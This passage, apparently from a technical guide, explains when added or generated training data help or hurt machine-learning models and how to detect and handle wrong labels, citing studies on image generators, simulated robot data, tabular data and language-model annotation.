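*A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the best number of examples to add. With n real examples, it is n/(2nt − 1), where t is the squared mismatch between the sources, scaled by how much information one example provides about the quantity being estimated. If 2nt is 1 or less, it is best to add every available example. For the blood test's threshold, t is 1.6²/10², or 0.0256, and the formula gives 24. In practice, t is as hard to estimate as the mismatch D in mean estimation. Still, the paper's algorithm applies the same theory to neural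 networks and beat the best earlier methods by an average of 1.5% on DomainNet while using 48% fewer examples.

Large networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit every example exactly. Song, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied linear models that do this in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*. When the true relation between inputs and outputs is weak compared with the noise, they found cases where adding data that follow a different relation always raises the test error. When the true relation is stronger, adding such data helps as long as the difference between the two relations is below a threshold that they calculate.

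Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* that if two sources follow the same rule and differ only in their inputs, training on a mixture can make the error fall at a faster rate, as the data grow, than training on either source alone. This happens only for certain combinations of inputs and dataset sizes. The added data can help by covering kinds of variation that are rare in the target data. Small language models showed a similar pattern.

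Added data can raise the error even when they follow the same labelling rule as the original data. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) considers additions chosen after looking at the training set, as when people duplicate examples of a rare class. In the worst case, such additions can raise the error by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, even though they are correctly labelled. Additions chosen without looking at the training set need not have this effect. Some learning methods avoid it however the additions are chosen, because another correct example never enlarges the set of inputs they get wrong.

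A team that cannot estimate the mismatch can still look for the turning point by trial. Yang and colleagues suggest adding outside data in steps and stopping when performance drops. In 15 text-classification cases, this used 65% less computation than a standard training procedure, with no loss of accuracy. The method needs a validation set large enough to show the drop. On the blood test it would probably stop in the wrong place, but the resulting loss would be at most 0.14 percentage points.

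## Comparing generated data with real data

Generated data can differ from reality in ways that data from a real source would not, and some of these differences are hard to see. Records from a second hospital, for example, at least describe real patients.

Generated data often lacks rare cases because many generators favour typical examples. Training on model output over several generations can make this loss worse. Generated images may also contain artefacts of the generating process, such as blurred edges or unnatural texture. Fine details may be wrong, as when a picture labelled "Airbus A320" shows an aircraft with the wrong number of engines. The style may also be too uniform, with every object sharp, centred and set against a plain background.

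Missing cases and a uniform style both change the distribution of inputs, so they are forms of covariate shift. Wrong detail is closer to label noise. For example, an image of a four-engined aircraft labelled "A320" is mislabelled, because the A320 has two engines.

### Checks for a gap, and what they miss

One way to compare generated data with real data is to train a classifier to tell them apart. Developers mix equal numbers of real and generated examples, label each by its origin, train the classifier on part of the mixture and measure its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means that the classifier did no better than chance, although a stronger one might. If the best possible classifier reaches 75%, the two distributions share half their probability, and if it reaches 100%, they do not overlap.

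High accuracy doesn't show that the difference matters. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, trained robot controllers on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. From the controllers' internal features, a small classifier could tell real from simulated examples almost perfectly in every setting. Yet the simulated data helped. Robots trained on real data alone succeeded in 25 of 90 real trials, and robots trained on the mixture in 46 of 90. (The second figure uses the best mixing ratio for each of three tasks, which flatters it somewhat.)

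Differences that are hard to see can do more harm than obvious ones. In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues used a second simulator in place of the real world and changed the mass, friction and size of its objects while keeping their appearance similar. In two of three tasks, controllers did worse than when the two simulators differed in both appearance and physics. The controllers probably used the wrong movements because they could not tell which physics applied. A classifier that receives only the inputs also misses wrong labels, such as guessed prices that are 10% too high paired with the estate agency's real advertisements.

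Many teams instead compute a distance between the two sets using features, the numbers that a trained network produces for each image. The Fréchet distance is a common choice for images. It uses only the mean and covariance of each set's features, where the covariance describes how much each feature varies and how features vary together. For a single feature, the usual score is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

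A single score cannot show which fault caused it. Suppose 1% of real cases form a rare group whose mean lies five standard deviations from that of the rest. A generator that omits the group entirely scores about 0.016. So does a generator that includes the group but shifts every case by 0.13 standard deviations. (For text, the distance between word frequencies is a similarly poor guide to which data are good for pretraining.)

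Coverage is a more direct test for missing cases. The team draws a ball around each real example, just large enough to reach, say, its fifth-nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the fraction of these balls that contain at least one generated example. A related metric, density, is based on how many balls each generated example falls into, scaled so that two identical distributions score about 1. A generator that keeps producing the same typical images tends to have high density and low coverage.

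*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) points out that coverage can stay high when proportions are wrong, because one generated example is enough to cover a ball. If a generator produces basement flats a tenth as often as they occur in the real data, a large enough sample may still cover them all. Overall coverage, like average accuracy, also falls very little when a small group is missing, so the team should compute coverage separately for each rare group and compare the group's share of the real data with its share of the generated data.

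Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on artificial data where the right answer was known. Coverage detected the loss of nine groups out of ten, but passed only five of 14 tests of basic behaviour. No measure reliably detected a large difference in one feature when the many other features were identical. All the measures varied with the size of the dataset, some even at around 10,000 examples. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none can show that a generator is good in absolute terms. Using the measures to compare two generators on the same real data is safer, though still not reliable in every case.

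The most direct check is to train one model on generated data alone and another on the same number of real examples, then compare them on real test data. This detects any fault that affects average performance on the task, including wrong labels. But it doesn't identify the fault, and the result may change with the type of model. A poor score also doesn't prove that the generated data would do harm when mixed with real data, because the real examples may supply what the generated ones lack.

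### Real images from the generator's own training set

A team usually generates images because it has no more real ones, but it may have access to the real images that trained the generator. Comparing generated images with an equal number of these can therefore be fair. In 2024, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, compared images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real images from LAION-2B, the collection of two billion captioned images on which it was trained. They retrieved real images whose captions contained the name of a class, or whose content or caption was close to it in meaning. They removed near-duplicates of test images and applied the same quality filter to both sources.

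They used each set to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for five tasks: recognising everyday objects (ImageNet), textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. At equal sizes, the generated images never beat the retrieved ones. The aircraft task had shown the largest gains from generated images in earlier work:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Number | Accuracy on aircraft |
|---|---|---|
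| None | 0 | 64.9% |
| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7% |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7% |

For these scores, Geng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, using the benchmark's real training images. By this measure, one retrieved image helped about as much as 33 generated ones. When CLIP chose among the class names without the classifier, training on generated images lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, cars and flowers. On textures, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.6% with 110,000 generated images, then fell with more. Adding generated images to the 139,000 retrieved aircraft images also made the model worse than using the retrieved images alone.

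Geng and colleagues suspected that generated images reduce accuracy through both artefacts and wrong visual content. To separate the two, they added random noise to retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. With moderate noise, this leaves the content of a photograph largely intact but introduces the generator's artefacts. On aircraft, even the lowest noise level reduced accuracy, so artefacts do harm by themselves. On ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed until the noise reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

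At that level, the treated photographs of aircraft had obvious artefacts but still showed the engines and wheels in the right places, and training on them worked much better than training on fully generated images of aircraft. Wrong content must therefore account for part of the gap too. Stronger noise damaged the engines and wheels, but training on the treated photographs still worked better than training on generated images. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the treated photographs kept the composition of real ones.

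This result is not very surprising, because a generator trained only on LAION-2B cannot contain more information about that collection than the collection itself. The generator could still produce useful combinations that are rare or absent in the collection, and Geng and colleagues recommend trying this. Retrieval is impossible when the generator's training data are secret or private, as with hospital records. When the data are public, a team should try retrieval before generating images.

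### What newer image generators changed

Image generators have since become much better at producing realistic pictures and following instructions. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested whether their output had also become better training data. They took thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025, generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, and trained a classifier on each set. The prompt was just the name of the class. Five of the thirteen give an idea of the trend:

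| Source of training images | Released | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on the same generator's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

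The decline isn't steady from one model to the next, but the oldest generator produced the best training data and the newest produced the worst. Ranking the generators by accuracy on generated images would have put Qwen-Image far above Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Classifiers trained on real photographs easily recognised most generated images, so each image usually showed the right object. The problem was that the images varied too little. Many of the generators that did badly had high density and low coverage, and the newer ones often centred the object against a blurred or plain background.

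Detailed prompts helped, especially with newer generators. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences and used the descriptions as prompts, which raised both coverage and accuracy on real images. A team with no real photographs could not use this method and would have to get variety from another source.

Better prompts did little to improve texture. A classifier given only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show shapes, lost much more accuracy from training on generated images than one given only the depth of each point in the scene. Some of this damage arises because these generators work on compressed images and expand the result at the end. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and expanded real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's software and trained on the results, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%. For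 classifiers given only the finest detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

The study gave every generator the same low setting for how strongly the prompt steers the image, and that setting may have suited some generators better than others. The study also leaves out commercial models and any model released after August 2025. It still shows that newer generators do not necessarily produce better training data.

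### Which differences matter in a mixture

In *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025) studied which differences between real and generated inputs affect a model trained on both. They analysed linear regression with many features, where the same rule links inputs to answers in both sources. For large datasets with more real examples than features, the test error depends on the covariances of the two sources but not on their means. Under further assumptions, the same holds for models with more features than examples. The means do affect the test error when the model is trained on generated data alone.

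In the mean-estimation example, a wrong mean caused all the bias because the mean was the quantity to be estimated. Here the means describe the inputs, and every label is correct apart from random noise. Generated flats that are too large on average still show correctly how price changes with size. In a model with hundreds of features, a difference in means also affects very few directions, and the real examples already provide information about those.

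Too little spread has a different effect, as an example with two features shows. Suppose the price of a flat, measured from the average, depends linearly on its floor area and its distance from the city centre, plus noise with a variance of 1. Both features are scaled so that real flats have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated. The generator reproduces both means and the spread of floor area, but its distances have a standard deviation of only 0.2. All its prices follow the true rule, with the same noise.

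The model has to estimate one coefficient for each feature. The expected squared error of a coefficient is about 1 divided by the sum of that feature's squared values over the training set. For distance, 100 real flats contribute 100 to this sum, but 900 generated flats contribute only 900 × 0.2², or 36. Adding up the errors for both coefficients gives the test error in excess of the noise:

| Flats added to 100 real ones | Error from area | Error from distance | Total |
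|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 900 generated, distances too similar | 0.0010 | 0.0074 | 0.0084 |
| 900 selected for more varied distances | 0.0010 | 0.0041 | 0.0051 |
| 900 with the right spread | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |

The 900 generated flats are as useful as 900 real ones for learning about area, but only as useful as 36 for learning about distance. They do no harm, because their prices are right. Selection can recover some of the lost value. If the agency generates 7,200 flats and keeps the 900 whose distances are furthest from the average, the standard deviation of distance roughly doubles to 0.4 (third row).

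The Fréchet score of the original generator is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. A generator with the right spread but a mean distance 0.8 too high gets the same score, although only the wrong spread makes the data less useful for this task. Adding 900 flats from this second generator would give an error of about 0.0016, slightly lower than a perfect match would give.

Rezaei and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total spread relative to the real data, the best generated set has a covariance proportional to that of the real set. Their selection method, covariance matching, applies this to images one class at a time:

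1. Compute CLIP features for the real and generated images, and reduce them to the 32 directions in which the real features vary most.
2. Start with an empty selection.
3. Add the generated image that brings the covariance of the selection closest to that of the real images.
4. Repeat the third step until the selection is large enough.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, the ten-class image collection, with 200 real images per class and 800 selected from a pool of 10,000 generated ones:

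| Training method | Real only | 800 random added | 800 from best rival method | 800 by covariance matching | 800 real added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 44.4% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 54.0% | 61.1% |
| Learning from a larger model's outputs | 47.3% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 59.8% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained model | 63.4% | 67.7% | 68.2% | 69.2% | 74.4% |

When training from scratch, randomly chosen generated images gave 30% of the gain from 800 more real images, and those chosen by covariance matching gave 58%. Covariance matching beat the next best method in that row by 1.2 points, which could be chance because results varied by about 2 points between runs. Its leads in the other two rows are too large to be chance.

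However, the pool favoured the method because Rezaei and colleagues had deliberately restricted the variety of its generators. When the pool came from three text-to-image models, covariance matching still beat random choice by 3.2 points when training from scratch, but its lead over the best competing method shrank to 0.3 points. On 100 ImageNet classes with text-to-image models, taking the images closest to the average real one did slightly better than covariance matching (54.0% against 53.1%). Selecting images clearly helps in these experiments, but the evidence for covariance matching is strongest when the pool contains many near-identical images.

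Covariance matching cannot add cases that the generator never produced. It also doesn't check whether each image matches its label, so removing mislabelled images requires a separate step.

### Easy and hard cases in tables of records

A generator can accurately reproduce the distribution of each column in a table and still lose the relationships between columns. For example, shuffling the prices in a table of flats would leave the distributions of size and price unchanged, but the table would no longer show how price varies with size.

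Hansen, van der Schaar and colleagues (2023), in *Reimagining Synthetic Tabular Data Generation through Data-Centric AI*, found that generated data can closely match real data statistically and still be poor for training. They compared five generators on 11 tables, training classifiers on generated records and testing them on real ones. A Bayesian network had the highest fidelity score, 0.998 out of 1, but classifiers trained on its data had the lowest AUC, 0.622. TabDDPM, a diffusion model, had the lowest fidelity, 0.846, and the highest AUC, 0.813. Training on real data gave an AUC of 0.866.

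The proportion of easy and hard records was more informative than fidelity. Hansen and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool that flags records whose labels look doubtful given a classifier's predictions. They counted flagged records as "hard" and the rest as "easy". Hard records may be mislabelled, unusual or close to the boundary between classes. On a table of census records, all five generators had nearly perfect fidelity, but the proportion of easy records differed between them and was correlated with accuracy on real data. A team can make the same comparison by running one such tool on both its real and generated records.

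Hansen and colleagues also tried to correct the mix. They trained separate generators on the easy and hard records and combined the output in the original proportions. In some runs, they then removed the hard generated records. Classification improved in 13 of 15 comparisons, but by at most 1.64%, so the check is probably more useful for choosing a generator than for improving one.

Teams sometimes use synthetic records to decide which type of model to train later on real ones, which is also risky. Hansen and colleagues ranked eight types of classifier by their performance after training on real data, and again after training on generated data. Even for the best generator, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.52, and for the Bayesian network it was 0.16.

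### From simulated to real robots

A simulator's errors come from its designers' assumptions about cameras, objects and physics. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (*Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, 2025) measured how much such errors matter on six robot-arm and humanoid tasks, such as moving a cup or closing a cabinet door. With 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task, the robots succeeded in 45.3% of real trials on average. Adding 1,000 to 10,000 simulated demonstrations of each task raised the average to 81.1%. The simulated scenes had the same kinds of objects as the real ones and roughly the same camera position, but were not exact copies.

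Even simulations not designed for these tasks raised average success to 76.8%. When Maddukuri and colleagues left the simulated camera in its default position, success at moving a cup fell from 95% to 70%, only five points above the result with real data alone.

A simulator that produces good training data can still be a poor place to measure success. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran the same five robot controllers in a simulator and on a real arm, with objects in matching positions. All five did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points, although their ranking was the same in both. One controller put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes much of the failure on bin tasks to the real plastic bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. Testing the same controller in both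 settings can expose an error like this, and developers can then correct the simulated bin's mass and generate new demonstrations.

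## Finding and handling wrong labels

Inputs that closely resemble real ones can still have wrong labels. Suppose the estate agency wants to predict whether a flat needs renovating, and has a language model label its old advertisements. The damage depends more on whether the wrong labels form a pattern than on how many there are.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors vary unpredictably between examples, such as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Systematic errors recur in the same circumstances. If the language model interprets "full of potential" as praise, it will label every flat described that way as needing no work. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives similar examples, such as a model that consistently scores texts higher than people do.

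People make systematic errors too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that some items are harder to label and some annotators are less reliable, although much of the literature treats human errors as random. But annotators on a team have different habits, and their mistakes partly cancel. A single generator applies the same learned rule to every example, so most of its mistakes are biased in the same direction.

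A second language model can miss wrong labels because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, though some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys that mark correct answers as wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

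### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

Suppose there are C classes, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the C − 1 wrong classes. The right label occurs with probability 1 − e, and each wrong label with probability e/(C − 1). The right label is the most common as long as e is below (C − 1)/C, which is 90% for ten classes. If all the errors go to one wrong class, that class becomes more common than the right one once e exceeds 50%.

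A model with enough data and flexibility can learn the right label for each kind of input if that label is the most common one. For a model trained on another model's labels, *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives the slightly stricter condition that the right label must be more common than each wrong one by some margin.

These limits apply to each kind of input separately. Suppose 5% of the advertisements say "full of potential" and the language model mislabels every flat in that group that needs work. These mistakes add at most 5 percentage points to its overall error rate, but more labels from the same source would reinforce them.

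Random errors below the limit still make data less informative. Suppose 55% of flats described as "charming" need work, and the agency wants to learn whether most of them do. With n labels, the estimated share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so with 400 correct labels the 5-point gap between 55% and one half is two standard errors. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the observed share is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 53%. The gap is then only 3 points, and the agency needs about 1,110 labels for the same certainty. If 40% are wrong, the observed share is 51% and the agency needs 10,000 labels.

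In general, random errors between two classes multiply the gap by 1 − 2e, and the data needed grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Random error rate | Data needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

The same reasoning shows when adding labels with random errors does harm. If the agency pools 1,000 correct labels with another 1,000, 20% of which are wrong, the mixture is as informative as 1,280 correct labels. If 40% of the added labels are wrong, the mixture is only as informative as 720 correct labels, so the agency would have done better without the addition. When all labels have equal weight, a small addition does harm if its error rate is above 25%. At 40%, the agency would need more than 15,000 added labels to do better than with its own 1,000.

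### The Peng and Jin experiments

To test the effect of random errors, Peng and Jin trained classifiers, image generators and a language model from scratch. They added as many as one wrong label for every correct one, and trained for longer so that the models still saw the same number of correct labels. For the language model, GPT-2, they replaced the correct next token with a random one.

| Model | Measure | No wrong labels | One wrong per correct label |
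|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 classifier | Accuracy | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet classifier, 100 classes | Accuracy | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet classifier, 1,000 classes | Accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10 image generator | Images that match the requested class | 94.1% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-100 image generator | Images that match the requested class | 65.2% | 17.0% |
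| GPT-2 | Test loss | 2.87 | 3.59 |

The small rise on the full ImageNet set depended on the extra training. Peng and Jin offer two explanations for the differences between models. The first is how much information the input carries compared with the output. A classifier produces one label from a whole image, whereas the generator has to produce a whole image from one label. The second is the total amount of correct information. ImageNet has 1.28 million images, and the parameter changes from correct examples tend to point in similar directions, while those from random errors largely cancel. In GPT-2, these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between pairs of correct examples and about zero between pairs of corrupted ones.

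To test the first explanation with more realistic errors, they trained a "noisy teacher" for only 5,000 steps on each of two tasks, translation and news summarisation, and replaced half of the correct outputs in the training data with the teacher's. The test loss rose by 31.5% for translation, where the inputs are short, and by 17.9% for summarisation, where they are long. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the tasks differ in many other ways, including how bad the teacher's outputs were. Summarisation also started from a higher loss, and the absolute rises were closer, at 0.80 and 0.61.

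Wrong labels harm generators more than classifiers, mostly because a classifier gives only its most likely answer, while a generator reproduces the full mix of images under each label, including the mislabelled ones. The classifier's answer stays right as long as the right label is the most common. But if half the images labelled "cat" show something else, a generator that learned the data perfectly would draw a cat only half the time when given that label. Halving the CIFAR-10 generator's original 94.1% gives 47%, not far above the measured 40.6%. The generated images stayed about as realistic as before.

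GPT-2 also probably still ranked the likely next tokens almost as well as before. If half the training targets are random, a model that learned the data perfectly would give each real next token about half its proper probability, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. GPT-2's measured loss rose by 0.72, only slightly more.

The evidence that a large dataset protects a classifier is less clear than the table suggests. Peng and Jin report 600 passes through the full ImageNet set at the highest error rate, but only 150 through the 100-class subset, so part of the subset's loss probably comes from shorter training.

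Peng and Jin also drew new errors throughout training, so each image appeared with its correct label about half the time. In a stored dataset, a wrong label is the same on every pass, so a model can memorise it. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), image classifiers had fitted 99–100% of such errors after 40 passes. When 60% of the labels were randomly wrong, removing suspect examples and retraining raised accuracy by 28 to 47 points. A team that buys or generates a dataset should therefore expect more harm than Peng and Jin measured.

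Finally, Peng and Jin made the errors systematic by always replacing a label with the next class in the list. With one wrong label for every two correct ones, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 88.0%, close to the 89.2% for random errors. With one wrong label for every correct one, accuracy fell to 40.7% on CIFAR-10 and 33.4% on CIFAR-100. At that ratio, the right label and a single wrong one are equally common, so even a good model can only guess between them.

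### Models trained on a language model's labels

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, had language models mark names and technical terms in text, then trained smaller models on the results. The scores are F1 on correctly labelled test sets:

| Dataset | Language model itself | Small model, language model's labels | Small model, correct labels |
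|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 types of name) | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The small models performed about as well as the model that labelled their data. If that model's errors had been random, the small models could have averaged many of them out and outperformed it. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that classifiers trained on such labels also stop improving early as the dataset grows. On one product-classification task, training on labels from a language model with 3 billion parameters gave 66.1% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for training on correct labels.

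Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, looked at which classes language models confuse. When one model classified how two things in a sentence relate, about half of its labels were wrong. The mistakes tended to confuse related classes, and three language models made similar ones. Methods that work when errors are spread evenly across classes may therefore do much worse on generated labels.

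A team can get a first estimate of the error rate by checking a random sample of labels by hand. If 20 of 200 labels are wrong, the true rate is probably between 6% and 15%. The team should also note the direction of each error. If 18 of the 20 errors are flats that need work but were labelled fine, the labeller is biased.

### Searching for wrong labels

Confident learning, which *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced, finds suspect labels by comparing them with the predictions of models that have not seen them:

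1. Split the training set into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and have it predict class probabilities for the fourth, then repeat until every example has a prediction.
2. For each class, take all the examples with that label and average the probability that the models give to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If an example's probability for some other class exceeds that class's threshold, count it as a likely error. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
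4. From these counts, estimate how many labels of each class are wrong, and flag that many of the least plausible examples.

The method assumes that a model trained on the other parts will not repeat the mistake, which is reasonable for scattered errors. But if every "full of potential" flat has the same wrong label, all four models learn the same wrong rule and predict that label.

Small-loss selection treats a high loss early in training as a sign of a wrong label, because networks usually fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, and each picks the low-loss examples in every batch for the other to learn from. DivideMix splits the examples into low-loss and high-loss groups, and keeps the high-loss inputs but ignores their labels. Both methods fail when wrong labels are no harder to fit than correct ones, according to *Benchmarking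 Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026).

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many such methods. Each one flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels missed, which is also the percentage of flags that fell on correct labels:

| Labels | Wrong | Loss at end of training | Confident learning | Margin averaged over training |
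|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, errors to one class | 20% | 13.3 | 33.1 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, random errors | 20% | 12.6 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, errors to one class | 20% | 49.3 | 63.1 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, least accurate human labels | 40% | 15.8 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| Clothing photos from the web | 38% | 32.3 | 38.4 | 28.4 |
| Food photos from the web | 19% | 43.8 | 44.7 | 35.1 |

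The method in the last column, the averaged margin, averages a model's predicted probabilities over all passes through the data, then compares the given label with the most likely alternative. It needs only one ordinary training run and did best or nearly best throughout, but it still misses more than a quarter of the errors in the web photos. Confident learning has several variants, and the one shown flags a set number of examples per class. In one clothing class, which had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, most methods did no better than chance, as expected when most labels are wrong.

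Pickler and colleagues stopped training before the models had memorised many wrong labels. After that point, the loss is far less useful for finding them. Using the least accurate human labels for CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that a random wrong label had a higher loss than a random correct one 98% of the time after two passes through the data, and 76% of the time after 40.

Li and colleagues propose a different test for teams that have only the finished model. An example's gradient gives the change in each parameter that would make the model fit that example better. They keep only the relative sizes of these changes, which depend much less on how well the model has already fitted the label. They then find the other class whose examples have the most similar pattern, relabel the example with that class and recompute its pattern. They flag the example if it fits the new class better than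 it fitted the old one. On the same labels after 40 passes, this test ranked a wrong label as more suspect than a correct one 96.5% of the time.

It took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning needed four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes. When the mislabelled images in each class all got the label of one similar class, 5% of the labels it flagged on CIFAR-100 were actually correct, against 44% for confident learning. But it was much weaker on text, where it ranked pairs correctly 72% of the time. Other scores that use only the finished model ranked 53% to 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Anyone checking language-model labels on text should therefore save predictions from early in training, or rely more on checks by hand.

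### When filters discard correct examples

All these methods look for examples where a model's prediction differs from the label, so they also flag correctly labelled examples that are unusual or hard. On CIFAR-100 with only correct labels, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the images.

Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, applied confident learning to three Russian text datasets and retrained without the flagged examples. As a control, they removed equal numbers at random. The scores are F1 averaged over classes:

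| Task | Training texts | Removed | F1 before | F1 after filtering | F1 after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in forum posts | 49,123 | 4% | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| Is the sentence acceptable Russian? | 8,524 | 18% | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
| Does one text follow from another? | 2,337 | 35% | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |

Filtering clearly beat random removal on two tasks, so the flags were somewhat informative. But the useful comparison is with removing nothing, and filtering lowered two scores relative to that. On the acceptability task, 1,289 of the 1,567 removed sentences were labelled "unacceptable", the rarer class. The classifier was weak on this task, so its disagreement with a label was poor evidence that the label was wrong, and many of those labels were probably right. The one gain, on the smallest dataset, was about four texts in a test set of about 290, which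 could easily be chance.

Filtering is more likely to help when errors are common and the model is otherwise strong. Li and colleagues retrained image classifiers after removing flagged examples in 22 settings where about 5% to 60% of labels were wrong. Accuracy rose in every setting, by 11.5 points on average, while removing random examples changed it by less than two points in either direction. Before deleting anything, a team can check 100 flagged examples by hand and measure what share of each class the filter would remove.

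### Training with the wrong labels left in

Loss correction keeps every example and accounts for labelling errors during training. It uses a noise matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label. Suppose a check by hand shows that the language model labels 30% of flats in need of work as fine, and never makes the opposite mistake. During training, the classifier estimates the chance that a flat needs work, and the matrix converts this into the chance of each label. If the classifier is 99% sure that a flat needs work, the predicted chance of the label "fine" is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3, or about 31%. If the label is "fine", the loss is then −ln 0.31, or 1.2, instead of −ln 0.01, or 4.6, so a wrong label does much less to change a correct estimate. After training, the agency uses the classifier without the matrix.

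This works if the matrix is accurate and errors depend only on the true class. If the language model mislabels every flat described as "full of potential" and no others, a single error rate of 30% is wrong for both groups. The number of rates to estimate also grows quickly with the number of classes, reaching 90 for ten classes. Ye and colleagues look for likely true labels among similar texts and refine them during training, which avoids relying on a single matrix. Their method improved classifiers by 7.2% on average when language models had produced the labels without examples to follow.

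A robust loss limits the effect of wrong labels without needing an estimate of the errors. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few labels with very low probability can dominate training. Generalised cross-entropy replaces it with (1 − p^q)/q, where q lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies each example's influence on the parameters by p^q. With q = 0.7, a label with a probability of 50% keeps 62% of its influence, and one with a probability of 1% keeps 4%. The assumption is again that implausible labels are wrong, so hard but correct examples lose influence too. However, they stay in the training set and regain influence if the model later gives their labels a higher probability.

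Merdjanovska and colleagues found that ignoring suspicious disagreements between the model and the label can raise or lower F1, depending on which ones the loss ignores. On BC5CDR, the labels generated by language models mostly erred by missing terms. Ignoring every suspicious disagreement lowered the average F1 from 69.6 to 64.4, while ignoring only those where the trained model found a term and the label had none raised it to 70.7. In one version of Wikigold, where 64% of the errors were names marked by mistake, ignoring suspicious marked names raised F1 from 60.2 to 64.8. Checking a sample by hand would show which kind of error is most common. Most of these gains are still small compared with the gap between training on generated labels and training on correct ones.

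### Relabelling

Correcting a wrong label suits hard cases better than deletion because it keeps the example. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studied systems that decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Standard systems had scored between 79% and 83% for a decade. When a frontier language model relabelled their training texts, with no other change, three of these systems improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled.

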